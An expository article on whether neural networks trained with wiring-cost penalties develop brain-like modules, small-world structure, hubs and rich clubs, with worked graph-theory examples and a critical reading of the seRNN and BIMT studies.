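# Hubs and small-world structure in neural networks trained with wiring costs

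## What hubs, small worlds and a connective core are, and how they are measured

The nerve fibres that connect a brain's cells take up space and use energy, and long fibres need more of both than short ones. In most artificial neural networks, a connection is just a number in a table, and no unit is nearer to one neighbour than to another. In recent years, researchers have given the units positions in space, penalised long connections during training, and examined the structure of the resulting networks. These networks often have modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Mammalian cortex, the outer layer of the brain, also has modules.

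Cortex also has hubs, regions with far more connections than average, and these hubs connect heavily to one another. It is less clear whether a wiring cost produces a core of interlinked hubs as well as modules. This matters for a theory of consciousness. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2010) proposed that the brain's interlinked hubs are the anatomical basis of a "global workspace", a shared medium through which otherwise separate brain processes influence one another. If physical limits force a network to develop such a core, AI models trained without those limits may have no equivalent.

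### Wiring cost in brains and in training

Shanahan counts the costs of wiring as including the space a nervous system takes up and the energy an animal spends running it and carrying it about. He infers that brains must be sparse, with only a small fraction of the possible connections present, because connections are costly. *Prefrontal connectomics* (Haber, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains that anatomists often use the length of a nerve tract as a proxy for its cost. In animals they can trace the curved route of the fibres directly, but with brain scans they often use the straight-line distance between two regions instead.

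An artificial neural network consists of units, each with a level of activity, and weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers another's. In a recurrent network the units feed back on one another, so activity at one moment shapes activity at the next and the network can hold information over time. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the network performs its task. Researchers who want the finished network to have some further property can add a penalty term to the loss. A simple one is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights:

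loss = task error + β × Σ |wᵢⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and β sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Training then pushes weights that contribute little towards zero, and the network becomes sparse. Position plays no part in this. To bring distance in, researchers give every unit a position (spatial embedding) and multiply each weight by the length dᵢⱼ of its connection:

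loss = task error + β × Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

The sum in this second formula is the wiring cost. A weak long connection can add as much to it as a strong short one. Some models, such as the spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN) of 2023, multiply in another factor. Because the wiring cost includes the absolute weights, it also makes a network sparse. An experiment on spatial embedding therefore needs an L1 network for comparison, since researchers could otherwise mistake a feature that comes from sparsity alone for an effect of distance.

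"Wiring cost" has a looser meaning in neuroscience too. *Complex network measures of brain connectivity* (Rubinov and Sporns, 2010), a guide to the measures described below, uses the term for the average number of connections per node, regardless of how long the connections are.

### Modularity and small-worldness

The measures come from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. A graph has nodes, which may be single units or whole brain regions, and links between them. A node's degree, k, is its number of links.

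Modularity, Q, compares the links that fall inside modules with the number that chance would put there. For a given division of the network into modules,

Q = Σᵤ (eᵤ − aᵤ²)

where eᵤ is the share of all links that lie inside module u, and aᵤ is the share of all link ends that attach to nodes in u. If links fell without regard to the modules, eᵤ would be about equal to aᵤ² and Q would be near 0. The division itself is not known in advance, so an algorithm searches for the one with the highest Q. Rubinov and Sporns note that such algorithms generally estimate the best division and do not compute it exactly, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in Q between studies.

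Small-worldness combines two quantities, clustering and path length. The clustering coefficient of a node is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that also link to each other, and C is the average over all nodes. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of links that lead from one to the other, and L is the average over all pairs of nodes. Path length does not depend on the physical length of the links. Haber and colleagues give the example of two widely separated areas of cortex that have a short path between them because they are directly connected.

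The mathematicians Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described small-world networks in 1998. They started from a ring in which every node links only to its near neighbours, then moved a few link ends to random places. Clustering hardly fell, but the average path became much shorter, because each moved link acted as a shortcut for many pairs of nodes. A small-world network in their sense has far more clustering than a random network and paths about as short. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, put the two comparisons into a single number, which later work usually writes as σ:

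σ = (C / C₀) / (L / L₀)

C₀ and L₀ are the values for a random network with the same numbers of nodes and links. By this definition, a network is a small world if σ is above 1.

A network of 100 units with 10% of the possible links has about 10 links per unit. If the links are random, two neighbours of a unit are as likely to be linked as any other pair, so the clustering C₀ is near 0.10. A common approximation for the path length of a random network with n units and k links per unit is ln n / ln k, which here is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2.0. If a trained network with the same number of units and links has clustering of 0.25 and a path length of 2.4, its small-world index σ is (0.25 / 0.10) / (2.4 / 2.0) = 2.5 / 1.2, or about 2.1.

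That approximation is crude. *Average path length in random networks* (Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst) derives a closer one, (ln n − 0.577) / ln k + 0.5, which gives 2.25 for the same case and raises σ to about 2.3. Researchers can avoid the problem by generating random networks and measuring them, but the example shows how much σ can change with the choice of baseline for the same trained network.

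σ also depends on a network's size and density. Humphries and Gurney found that σ rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes across a broad sample of real networks, from food webs to the internet, so σ alone is not enough to compare a small trained network with a large brain map. They also showed that σ falls towards 1 as a network gains links, since a random network of the same density then has high clustering too. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, add that the usual measures leave out the strength of connections. This is a practical difficulty in trained networks, where nearly every pair of units may have a positive or negative weight between them and the researcher has to choose a threshold below which a weight does not count as a link. Rubinov and Sporns observe that such thresholds are often arbitrary and recommend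 measuring a network across a broad range of them.

They also warn that σ can indicate a small world even when paths are long. For example, in a ring of 100 units, each linked only to its five nearest neighbours on either side, the average path is about 5.5 steps, more than twice the value for a random network. But clustering is also high, at 0.67, so σ is about 2.7, higher than for the trained network in the example above. C and L therefore need to be reported separately.

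### Hubs, connector hubs and rich clubs

Q, C and L are totals or averages over the whole network. To find hubs, researchers look at how links are distributed among individual nodes. The simplest sign of a hub is a high degree. Another is a high betweenness centrality, which is the fraction of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through that node.

Two hubs of equal degree can occupy very different places in a modular network. A provincial hub has most of its links inside its own module. A connector hub has links spread over several. The participation coefficient, which Roger Guimerà and Luís Amaral introduced in 2005, measures the difference:

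P = 1 − Σₘ (kₘ / k)²

Here kₘ is the number of the node's links that go to module m. A node with ten links split 4, 3 and 3 over three modules has P = 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three modules. A node with all ten links in one module has P = 1 − 1 = 0. P does not measure how many links a node has, so a node with only two links, one to each of two modules, has P = 0.5 even though it is not a hub by any ordinary standard. A connector hub needs both a high degree and a high P.

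The hubs of a network may or may not link to one another. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, contrast power grids, where hubs link strongly among themselves and can share a station's load, with networks of interacting proteins, where they do not. The rich-club coefficient captures this. For any degree k, remove every node with k links or fewer. If N nodes remain, with E links between them, then

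Φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1))

which is the fraction of possible links among the remaining nodes that exist. This rises with k even in random networks, because nodes with many links are more likely to meet by chance. Researchers therefore shuffle the links many times while keeping every node's degree the same, and divide by the average result, Φ₀(k):

Φnorm(k) = Φ(k) / Φ₀(k)

If 12 nodes pass the cut-off, they can have up to 66 links among themselves. If 50 of those links exist and the shuffled networks average 40, Φnorm is 50 / 40 = 1.25. Values above 1 over a range of cut-offs k indicate a rich club, a set of hubs more densely linked to one another than their degrees would predict.

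### Modular small worlds without hubs

A network can score high on both Q and σ without having a hub. An example is a network of 100 units in ten modules of ten. Each unit is linked to the other nine in its module and to exactly one unit elsewhere, and at least one link joins every pair of modules. No unit is a hub, because every unit has ten links. The network has 500 links, about 10% of those possible, and 450 of them lie inside modules, so Q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Clustering is 0.8, against 0.10 in a random network. No unit is more than three steps from any other, the average path is about 2.6, and σ is close to 7.

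Unlike the plain ring, this network has short paths and is a true small world. Yet every unit has ten links and the same low participation, 0.18, so there are no hubs to form a rich club. Shanahan made the same point in general terms. Joining dense clusters with a few randomly chosen links produces a modular small-world network, but there is no statistical reason for connector hubs to appear in it. A rise in Q and σ under a wiring penalty therefore doesn't show whether a network has a core. To show that, an experiment also has to report the degrees, the participation of the best-connected units and the links between them.

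### Shanahan's connective core

Shanahan starts from the global workspace theory of the psychologist Bernard Baars. On this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. They compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts whatever gains access to all the other processes. Only processing that passes through the workspace is conscious, and it allows the whole system to respond to a situation.

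In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan asks what wiring such a system would need. Any process must be able to influence any other quickly, so paths should be short. Wiring costs keep the network sparse. The network should also be modular, because a process can behave with some independence only if its parts are more tightly coupled to one another than to the rest of the brain. This argument for modules does not depend on wiring cost. Together, these requirements give a modular small world, which, as shown above, does not need hubs. Shanahan then adds connector hubs, which he defines as nodes that many of the paths between modules pass through. The connective core consists of these hubs and the links between them, which he compares to the major junctions and motorways of a road network. For networks with weighted links, he also includes any node joined to a hub by a sufficiently strong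 link.

Shanahan (2012), in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, describes the core more strictly, as a small set of hub nodes that are central to the whole network and "richly connected to each other". This is close to a rich club of connector hubs, and researchers can test for it with the participation and rich-club coefficients. The looser 2010 definition can identify a core in almost any network with connector hubs. Both texts refer to a "pronounced" core without giving a numerical threshold, so whoever measures it must decide how pronounced is enough.

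The paper assigns the core three roles. First, it broadcasts, since activity in it can influence much of the forebrain directly and the rest in a few steps. Second, it couples processes that have no direct connection, so that they can form a temporary coalition, for example when a crow combines what it knows about bending things with what it knows about reaching for food. Third, it makes coalitions compete, because its capacity is limited and one coalition at a time can dominate it. Many parallel processes then produce a series of single, brain-wide states.

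The argument about coupling also applies to wiring. Connecting every group of neurons directly to every other group it might have to work with would take a prohibitive amount of wiring. For 1,000 groups, linking all pairs would take 499,500 connections, while linking each group to a single shared hub would take 1,000. By this reasoning, a limit on wiring favours a core, provided that almost any process may need to join with almost any other, which may not be true of a network that performs one fixed task.

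It is unclear how much of this depends on the core. Shanahan had built a model in which coalitions of oscillators form and break up, and he notes that its connections were modular and small-world but had no connective core. Some of the dynamics the theory requires can evidently occur without one, although he did not regard the model as a full implementation of his hypothesis. The hypothesis also says that one coalition shuts out its rivals, which can't be established from wiring alone. A rich club in a trained network would be consistent with a workspace, but showing that it works as one would require evidence about activity.

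### The evidence from brain maps

The main evidence in Shanahan's book is a map of human cortex from *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Hagmann et al., 2008). The study used diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that infers the routes of nerve fibres from how water moves along them. The map divided cortex into 66 regions, which fell into six modules. Twelve were connector hubs, and they lay along the midline of the brain from front to back. The study also identified a "structural core" of densely interlinked regions towards the back of the brain, including the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Shanahan was somewhat cautious about the result because the map left out the thalamus and other structures beneath the cortex, the techniques were new, and he thought it unwise to rely heavily on any one connection matrix.

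Van den Heuvel and Sporns tested directly whether the hubs link to one another. They mapped 82 regions in 21 people, this time including structures below the cortex, and kept the links that appeared in at least 75% of the subjects. The rich-club coefficient, normalised against 1,000 shuffled networks, was above 1 and rose across degree cut-offs from 11 to 17. The result also held when they weighted the links by the number of reconstructed fibres, and in a finer map of 1,170 cortical patches. At the highest cut-off, the rich club had 12 members: the precuneus, superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex, hippocampus, putamen and thalamus, each on both sides of the brain.

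These regions are both well connected and central. At least one rich-club member lay on 89% of the shortest paths between regions outside the club, compared with 32% for randomly chosen sets of the same size. In a simulation, deleting the links between members reduced the network's global efficiency, a measure based on the inverse of path length, by 18%. Removing the same total weight of other links reduced it by about 5% at most. The cortical members were connector hubs, with participation above 0.5, but the thalamus and putamen were provincial hubs. The rich club and Shanahan's core overlap but are not identical.

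In the same study, the unweighted group brain network had a Q of 0.44. Its clustering was 3.3 times the random value and its path length 1.17 times, so σ was about 2.8. The hubless network of 100 units described above has a higher Q and a higher σ. The two networks differ in size and density, so the comparison is loose, but nobody could tell from Q and σ alone that the brain network is the one with the rich club.

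Other species have similar structures. Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012), in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex and Its Role in Network Communication*, reported a rich club in the macaque, using tracer studies, which follow fibres directly instead of relying on scans. A 2012 paper by Shanahan suggested that birds should have a core too, and a later analysis, *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, found a core of five interlinked hubs in the pigeon. Some of these hubs probably share no common ancestor with the mammalian regions that do similar work, so the arrangement may have evolved more than once. Repeated evolution would be expected if some general pressure favours a core, but it does not show what that pressure is.

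### The cost of hubs

Saving wire alone is unlikely to explain hubs, because hubs use a great deal of it. In *High-cost, high-capacity backbone for global brain communication* (2012), van den Heuvel, Sporns and others measured this in two groups of 40 people. The links between rich-club regions accounted for 40% of the cortical network's total communication cost, more than their density alone would predict. The rich club also carried much of the potential traffic, with 69% of the shortest paths between regions running through it.

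Tracer data from animals are consistent with this. According to *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome*, links between rich-club regions in the rat were on average 1.25 times as long as links between ordinary regions. Their wiring cost, calculated as distance times connection strength, was 1.65 times as high. The mouse study *Wiring cost and topological participation of the mouse brain connectome*, based on 461 tracer injections, found that the brain as a whole uses more wire than the minimum, and that hubs with high participation have especially high wiring costs.

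Long connections are therefore concentrated on the regions that make up a core. A training penalty on length times weight falls most heavily on these connections and will tend to remove them unless the task gets worse without them. This is consistent with Shanahan's argument that a core saves wire, because he compares a core with direct links between all possible partners. In a trained network, the alternative that uses less wire than a core is usually a set of modules with few links between them. Models of real brains that trade wiring against path length explicitly oppose the penalty with a preference for short paths. In a network trained on a task, any opposing pressure has to come from the task or from another term in the loss.

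## The spatially embedded recurrent network of 2023

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, trained recurrent networks (seRNNs) with a penalty on long connections and found that they developed a modular, small-world structure. The loss also includes a measure of how well units communicate, which has its own effect on hubs.

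### The loss in three steps

The seRNN loss starts from the weights of the L1 penalty, multiplies each by distance to give the wiring cost, and then multiplies in a third quantity, the communicability Cᵢⱼ of the two units:

loss = task error + β × Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The units sit on a three-dimensional grid of 5 × 5 × 4 points, and dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between units i and j. Neighbours are one step apart, and opposite corners are 6.4 steps apart. A unit's distance to itself is zero, so the distance-weighted penalty, unlike L1, does not apply to its connection to itself.

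Estrada and Hatano introduced communicability in *Communicability in complex networks* (2007). A signal between two nodes can take many routes besides the shortest, so their measure counts all walks from one node to the other, including walks that double back. Longer walks count for less, because a walk of k steps is weighted by 1/k!, which is 1 for one step, 1/2 for two and 1/6 for three. The weighted sum for each pair of nodes is an entry in the exponential of the matrix that lists the network's links.

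The seRNN uses a version for weighted networks that Crofts and Higham introduced in 2009. It first divides each weight by the square root of the product of the strengths of its two units, where a unit's strength sᵢ is the sum of its absolute weights:

aᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| / √(sᵢ sⱼ)

C = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

According to *Validation of Network Communicability Metrics for the Analysis of Brain Structural Networks*, the division is meant to keep nodes of high strength from having undue influence on the measure. For example, if two units link only to each other, with a weight of 1, both have strength 1. The walks between them have one, three, five and so on steps, so C = 1 + 1/6 + 1/120 + …, or about 1.18. Doubling every weight in a network also doubles the strengths and leaves C the same, so C depends on the pattern of the weights and not on their overall size.

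### Which links the communicability factor makes cheap

Because C multiplies the weight, a link is penalized more if its two units communicate well. The table gives C for a link in some small networks where every link has a weight of 1 and runs both ways.

| Where the link is | Links at its two ends | C |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pair | 1 and 1 | 1.18 |
| Triangle | 2 and 2 | 0.70 |
| Ring of five units | 2 and 2 | 0.57 |
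| Star with 4 outer units | 4 and 1 | 0.59 |
| Star with 99 outer units | 99 and 1 | 0.12 |
| Between two hubs, each with 9 outer units | 10 and 10 | 0.13 |

A link is penalized less if the units it joins have other links. In very small networks, it hardly matters whether those other links are concentrated on one unit, and a link in the five-unit star is penalized slightly more than one in the ring. In larger networks, concentrating them on one unit greatly reduces the penalty. For a star with n outer units, C is 1.18/√n, which at 99 outer units is about a fifth of the value in a ring. The penalty is almost as low for a link between two hubs with ten links each, and such links between hubs make up a rich club.

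The communicability discount can outweigh distance. Suppose that one of the most central units on the 5 × 5 × 4 grid links to all 99 others, forming a star. The links have a total length of 225 steps. A closed loop that visits all 100 units one step at a time has a length of 100, so its wiring cost is less than half the star's. After multiplication by C, however, the penalty is about 27 for the star and 57 for the loop. Trained networks resemble neither, since their weights vary and they have a task to perform. But the seRNN penalty can clearly favor hubs, so any hubs in an seRNN could result from the communicability factor rather than from wiring cost.

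This effect depends on the division by strength. Without it, C would be over 1,000 for a link in the 99-unit star and about 1.6 for a link in the ring, and the penalty on hubs would be prohibitive.

Shared neighbours increase the penalty on a link. Every unit has two links in both the triangle and the ring, but in the triangle the two ends of each link also share a neighbour, and C is 0.70 instead of 0.57. For a given number of links per unit, the factor discourages clustering, so the clustering in seRNNs probably comes from distance or from the task.

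Achterberg and colleagues describe their networks as ones in which sparse connections constrain communication. A later paper from some of the same researchers, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), presents communicability as the counterpart of physical distance, a way of taking "topological distance" into account. The analogy is misleading in one respect, because communicability, unlike physical distance, is larger for units that are closer together in the network. The penalty therefore discourages good communication between linked units, while models that trade wiring against path length reward it. The network may still have short paths, because a link that duplicates no other route adds little to the penalty, and such links are often shortcuts.

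### The task and the two groups of networks

The researchers trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 networks with an L1 penalty, each with 100 recurrent units, on a task called one-choice inference. The network receives a goal, one of the four corners of a 3 × 3 grid, for 20 time steps. The goal disappears for 10 steps. Two options then appear for 20 steps, and the network must choose the one closer to the goal.

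Sheeran and colleagues, who used the same task, put chance performance at 25%. A network that ignored the goal and picked one of the two options at random would be right about half the time. The analysis included only networks with accuracy above 90%, which requires remembering the goal and combining it with the options.

The L1 networks control for sparsity. Another control keeps the distance penalty but shuffles the answers, so the network has nothing consistent to learn. This control is needed because a strong enough distance penalty would leave clusters of neighbouring units whatever the task was, and those clusters should not be mistaken for a way of solving it.

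Comparing the two groups is still not straightforward, because the same β does not penalize both equally. Distances above 1 raise the seRNN penalty, and values of C below 1 reduce it. The average difference between the groups therefore depends partly on the range of penalty strengths the researchers chose for each and on which networks passed the 90% threshold.

The task also gives the networks little use for long-range connections. In the set-up that Sheeran and colleagues describe, every unit receives the inputs directly, the output layer draws on every unit, and the penalty applies only to the recurrent weights between units. Information about the goal and the options therefore does not have to cross the grid to be combined. If two separate groups of units each compute part of the answer, the output layer can combine the parts at no wiring cost. Shanahan's argument for a connective core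 is based on processes that cannot access one another's information directly, which is not the situation here.

### Modules and small-worldness

In the preprint, the seRNNs were more modular than the L1 networks (Cohen's d = 1.07) and had higher small-worldness (d = 0.59). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time, and would have higher small-worldness about 66% of the time.

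The L1 networks also had σ above 1, so they too are small worlds by the usual definition. Networks without a wiring cost can also become modular. Sheeran and colleagues found that modularity rose during training in both kinds of network, including in versions with spiking units, and they conclude that "any network may become modular", although the seRNNs became more modular than the L1 networks.

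In the seRNNs of Sheeran and colleagues, longer connections tended to be weaker. The correlation between weight and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. L1 networks showed no such relation. The researchers also measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold much of the total weight. Among seRNNs, the more modular networks had lower entropy, while modular L1 networks had high entropy. The researchers infer that L1 networks can take many modular arrangements and seRNNs far fewer.

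A penalty on weights that does not depend on position also produces modularity and small-worldness, though to a lesser degree, so these properties are rather weak evidence that physical limits shaped a network. The decline of weight with connection length is better evidence, but the distance-based penalty produces it almost directly.

### Homophilic wiring rules

Achterberg and colleagues also compared their trained networks with generative network models. These models involve no task. They build a network one link at a time, and a simple rule sets the odds that the next link will join a particular pair of nodes. Arnatkeviciute, Fulcher and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome*, give the general form as

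θᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ^η × tᵢⱼ^γ

Here d is distance, t is some property of the pair's position in the network built so far, and the exponents η and γ set how strongly each affects the chance of a link. If η is −2, a pair twice as far apart is a quarter as likely to link, other things being equal. Under a homophilic rule, t is the overlap between the two nodes' connections, so nodes that share many neighbours are more likely to link.

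Akarca had earlier applied this kind of model to human brain scans in *A generative network model of neurodevelopmental diversity in structural brain organization*. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* extended the method to rodent neurons grown in a dish, and reported that homophilic rules had already fitted human brain networks very well. The seRNNs resemble brains in this respect too, since a generative model needs a homophilic rule to fit them.

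The reason for this is uncertain. *Premature birth changes wiring constraints in neonatal structural brain networks*, which found that homophilic models also fit the brains of newborns, cites the seRNN result in support of a theory that homophily is a heuristic for efficient communicability. Under this theory, each node needs only local information about shared neighbours for the whole network to carry signals well. The seRNN loss fits awkwardly with the theory, because it penalises communicability and, as the triangle shows, penalises a link more when its ends share a neighbour. Distance probably contributes, since units that are close together have mostly the same units nearby, but the generative models already account for distance separately. The task may also contribute, if units involved in the same part of it need connections to the same units.

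The study uses degree and betweenness, the two simplest signs of a hub, to evaluate generative models. The usual procedure compares the generated network with the real one on the distributions of degree, clustering, betweenness and connection length, and scores the model by the worst mismatch. A good score is not evidence of hubs, because a model can fit a network without hubs well by producing none.

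A generative model can match a network's degree distribution and still put the hubs in the wrong places. Arnatkeviciute and colleagues fitted 13 generative models to a human brain network of 360 regions. Their best model, which favoured links between nodes that already had many links, fitted all four distributions reasonably well. But the number of links a region had in the model was unrelated to the number it had in the brain (ρ = −0.05). The brain's hubs were spread across the cortex, while the model's were mostly in the temporal lobe. Even when they tuned the models to match each region's number of links, the correlation never rose above 0.3 in 260,000 runs. The fit to homophilic rules therefore supports a broad resemblance between seRNNs and brains, but doesn't show that their hubs are alike.

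### Goal information, mixed selectivity and activity

The researchers also found that the seRNN units whose activity carried information about the goal lay close together on the grid. A distance penalty should produce this clustering, because units that have to exchange signals incur a smaller penalty if they are neighbours. The clustering is hard to compare with the L1 networks, because position has no influence on their training. Their goal units could be clustered on a grid only by chance, but might still be just as closely connected to one another.

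Units in seRNNs also showed mixed selectivity, meaning that a single unit responded to a combination of variables, such as the goal and the options. Neurons in primate cortex often do the same. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), a press release on the study, calls this the more surprising result and explains that the same unit might encode several locations in the maze-like task. The seRNNs also had lower average activity, although neither penalty acts on activity directly, and Achterberg and colleagues describe the networks' code as energetically efficient. Mixed selectivity shows that single units combine different kinds of information, but not that the information reached them through a core, because every unit receives the goal and the options directly.

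The networks showed modularity, small-worldness, spatial clustering of function and mixed selectivity together only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. If the penalty is too weak, a network closely resembles an unconstrained one, and if it is too strong, the network cannot learn the task. Achterberg and colleagues regard finding these features together as the main result, because neuroscientists have usually studied them separately and a single optimisation process might account for all of them.

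The features appear together only within a narrow range of penalty strengths, which suggests that penalizing distant connections makes the combination possible without forcing it. Duncan Astle, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in the Gates Cambridge release, saying that the constraint on distant connections "forces artificial systems to produce some quite complicated characteristics". Evolution may have set a similar balance in brains, whereas the researchers tried many strengths and observed where the features coincided.

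### Hubs and the "strongly connected core"

The same release says that the networks "started to develop hubs", described as highly connected nodes that pass information across the network. The preprint does not report a test for hubs or for a rich club, and the abstract of the journal article mentions modular small-world networks but not hubs. As the previous section showed, a modular small-world network can lack hubs, because all its units can have the same number of links.

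The researchers refer to a "strongly connected core" of units that holds information about the goal. This term is less specific than Shanahan's "connective core." A unit can be strongly connected through a few very large weights, without having the many partners of a hub. Units in a connective core must be hubs with links across modules and to other hubs.

The shape of the grid could produce a strongly connected group even without any need for integration. On the 5 × 5 × 4 grid, one of the most central units is on average 2.3 steps from the others, while a corner unit is 3.8 steps away. The wiring penalty for connecting to the same set of partners is therefore about 1.7 times as large for the corner unit. Central units can keep more weight for a given penalty, whatever they do in the task. Arnatkeviciute and colleagues saw a similar effect in their best generative model, whose hubs gathered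 around centrally located regions, unlike the brain's. A convincing test for a core in an seRNN would need to compare the network with shuffled versions that preserve both connection lengths and degrees.

The core also plays a different role from Baars's workspace. It holds the goal in a form of working memory while the network waits for the options. The one-choice task has only one goal per trial, so the goal does not compete with other contents as it would in Baars's workspace. The goal also does not need to be broadcast, because every unit has already received it. The core might influence the rest of the network as a workspace would, but to show this the researchers would have to alter the core's activity and follow the effects elsewhere.

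Later work gives mixed hints about hubs. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, re-implemented the seRNN loss and found that on an artificial grid, units with many links tended to link to each other in two of three tasks. This result is an average over the whole network, not a rich-club test.

### A later network with a rich club

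In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test by training networks of 100 units whose positions matched 100 regions of the left half of the human cortex. Each network received a stimulus and had to respond when the same stimulus reappeared among distractors. Information entered only through 14 units in visual regions, and the output came only from 27 units in another set of regions, the default-mode network. Unlike in the 2023 design, signals had to travel through the trained network to affect the output.

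The researchers looked for hubs among the 59 units in between. They kept the strongest 20% of connections and followed the network's structure over the later part of training. The average degree of the best-connected fifth of units rose. Since the threshold fixed the total number of connections, this means the connections became less evenly distributed among the units. The rich-club coefficient, normalised against 1,000 shuffled networks, also rose, as did clustering, participation and the average length of connections. Most of the change came before the network had mastered the task.

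Networks with the same restricted inputs and outputs but no spatial term also developed some of these features early on, including clustering and participation. They lost much of this structure as their performance improved, while the spatially embedded networks kept it. Beyh and colleagues conclude that geometry and the restrictions on inputs and outputs act together.

This is the most direct evidence here that a spatially embedded network can develop interlinked hubs through training. It is weaker evidence that a wiring cost causes them, because the penalty was not a wiring cost. It had no communicability factor, and instead of penalizing long connections, it lowered the loss when weights were higher between near units than between distant ones. The formula uses signed weights, so a strongly negative weight between two distant units reduces the penalty. The hub analysis ignored the sign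 and counted such a weight as a strong connection, so the penalty may have encouraged some of the long connections.

That is probably not the whole explanation. The hubs grew while the network was getting better at the task and its weights were moving away from the pattern that the spatial term favoured. A plausible reason is that the network had to carry information from one set of units to another, which the 2023 networks did not have to do. Training seRNNs with restricted inputs and outputs, with and without the communicability factor, would show whether a true wiring cost has the same result.

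## Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) in *Seeing Is Believing* to make neural networks easier to interpret. Its penalty is a plain wiring cost without the communicability factor used in the seRNN loss, so it does not reduce the penalty for hubs. BIMT also allows units to swap positions during training, whereas units in an seRNN have fixed positions.

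### The penalty

Liu and colleagues worked mainly with layered networks, in which signals pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. They spread the units of each layer evenly along a line of width A and put a gap of y between one layer and the next. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two units plus the gap:

d = |x₁ − x₂| + y

loss = task error + λ × Σ |w| d

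Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did in earlier formulas. (A similar penalty applies to the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input.) Because d is a sum, the penalty splits into an L1 penalty, y × Σ |w|, and a sideways wiring cost, Σ |w| |x₁ − x₂|. Setting A to zero leaves only the L1 penalty, which gives the researchers a control.

The balance between the penalty's distance term, scaled by A, and its constant term, y, varied by task. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection across the full width of the network has about 21 times the penalty of a straight one with the same weight. With y = 0.5, which Liu and colleagues used for their larger tasks, the ratio is about 5.

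### How a swap frees a stranded unit

Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, cannot change a unit's position, and it may also fail to transfer the unit's function to a better-placed unit.

Suppose an input unit and an output unit are close together, and the network has to pass a value unchanged from one to the other. The signal goes through a hidden unit U, which is 10 steps from both, over two connections with a weight of 1. The wiring cost is 20. Another hidden unit, V, is only 1 step from both, but its connections to them have weights of 0. If V carried the signal instead, the wiring cost would be 2.

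If the units simply pass on their weighted input, the strength of each route is the product of its two weights. For V to carry 1% of the signal, both its weights must be 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the wiring cost. U's weights can then fall to √0.99, or about 0.995, which lowers the cost by only 0.1. The total rises from 20 to 20.1 and doesn't fall below 20 until V carries about 4% of the signal. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the total, so U keeps carrying the signal. Noise in training might carry a network over such a small hump, but downhill steps alone cannot reach the better solution.

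A swap exchanges the positions of U and V. Each unit keeps all its weights, so the network computes exactly what it did before, but the wiring cost drops at once from 20 to 2.

Trying every arrangement of a layer would take far too long, so BIMT only tries moving the most important units. It scores each unit's importance by adding up the absolute weights of its incoming and outgoing connections. Every 200 training steps, it takes the highest-scoring units in each layer (6 or 30, depending on the task). It tries swapping each one with every other unit in its layer, and makes the swap that reduces the wiring cost most, if any does.

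The importance score is a weighted version of degree, so a hub would be among the first units to get a better position. If its partners were spread across the neighbouring layers, it would tend to move towards the middle of them, where the penalty on its connections is lower. A swap does not give a unit any new partners, so every degree, path length and participation coefficient in the network is the same immediately afterwards. The swap can affect these measures only indirectly, by changing the penalty on each weight when training resumes.

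*Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* (Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that used gradient descent to learn each unit's two coordinates along with the weights. The researchers penalized weight times distance and added a second penalty on crowding, since the units could otherwise reduce the wiring cost by all moving to the same point. The network had to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its units separated into two clusters, one for each task. When the researchers cut the network in two and fed it one image at a time, its accuracy fell from 92% to 84%, while an ordinary network's fell from 92% to 33%. The two tasks were almost unrelated, however, so units connecting the clusters were of little use.

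### Results on small tasks

Some of the tasks in *Seeing Is Believing* were formulas with a known structure. In one, the first output depended on two of the four inputs and the second on the other two, and BIMT produced two separate modules. In another, three outputs were built from the squares of three inputs, and one hidden layer kept three active units, one for each square. A third formula was the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer of the network trained on this formula kept a single active unit, whose activity closely followed the quantity under the square root. All the information passed through this unit, which gives it a very high betweenness. But this bottleneck follows from the formula's structure, and the unit has few connections and does not link separate modules as a connector hub would.

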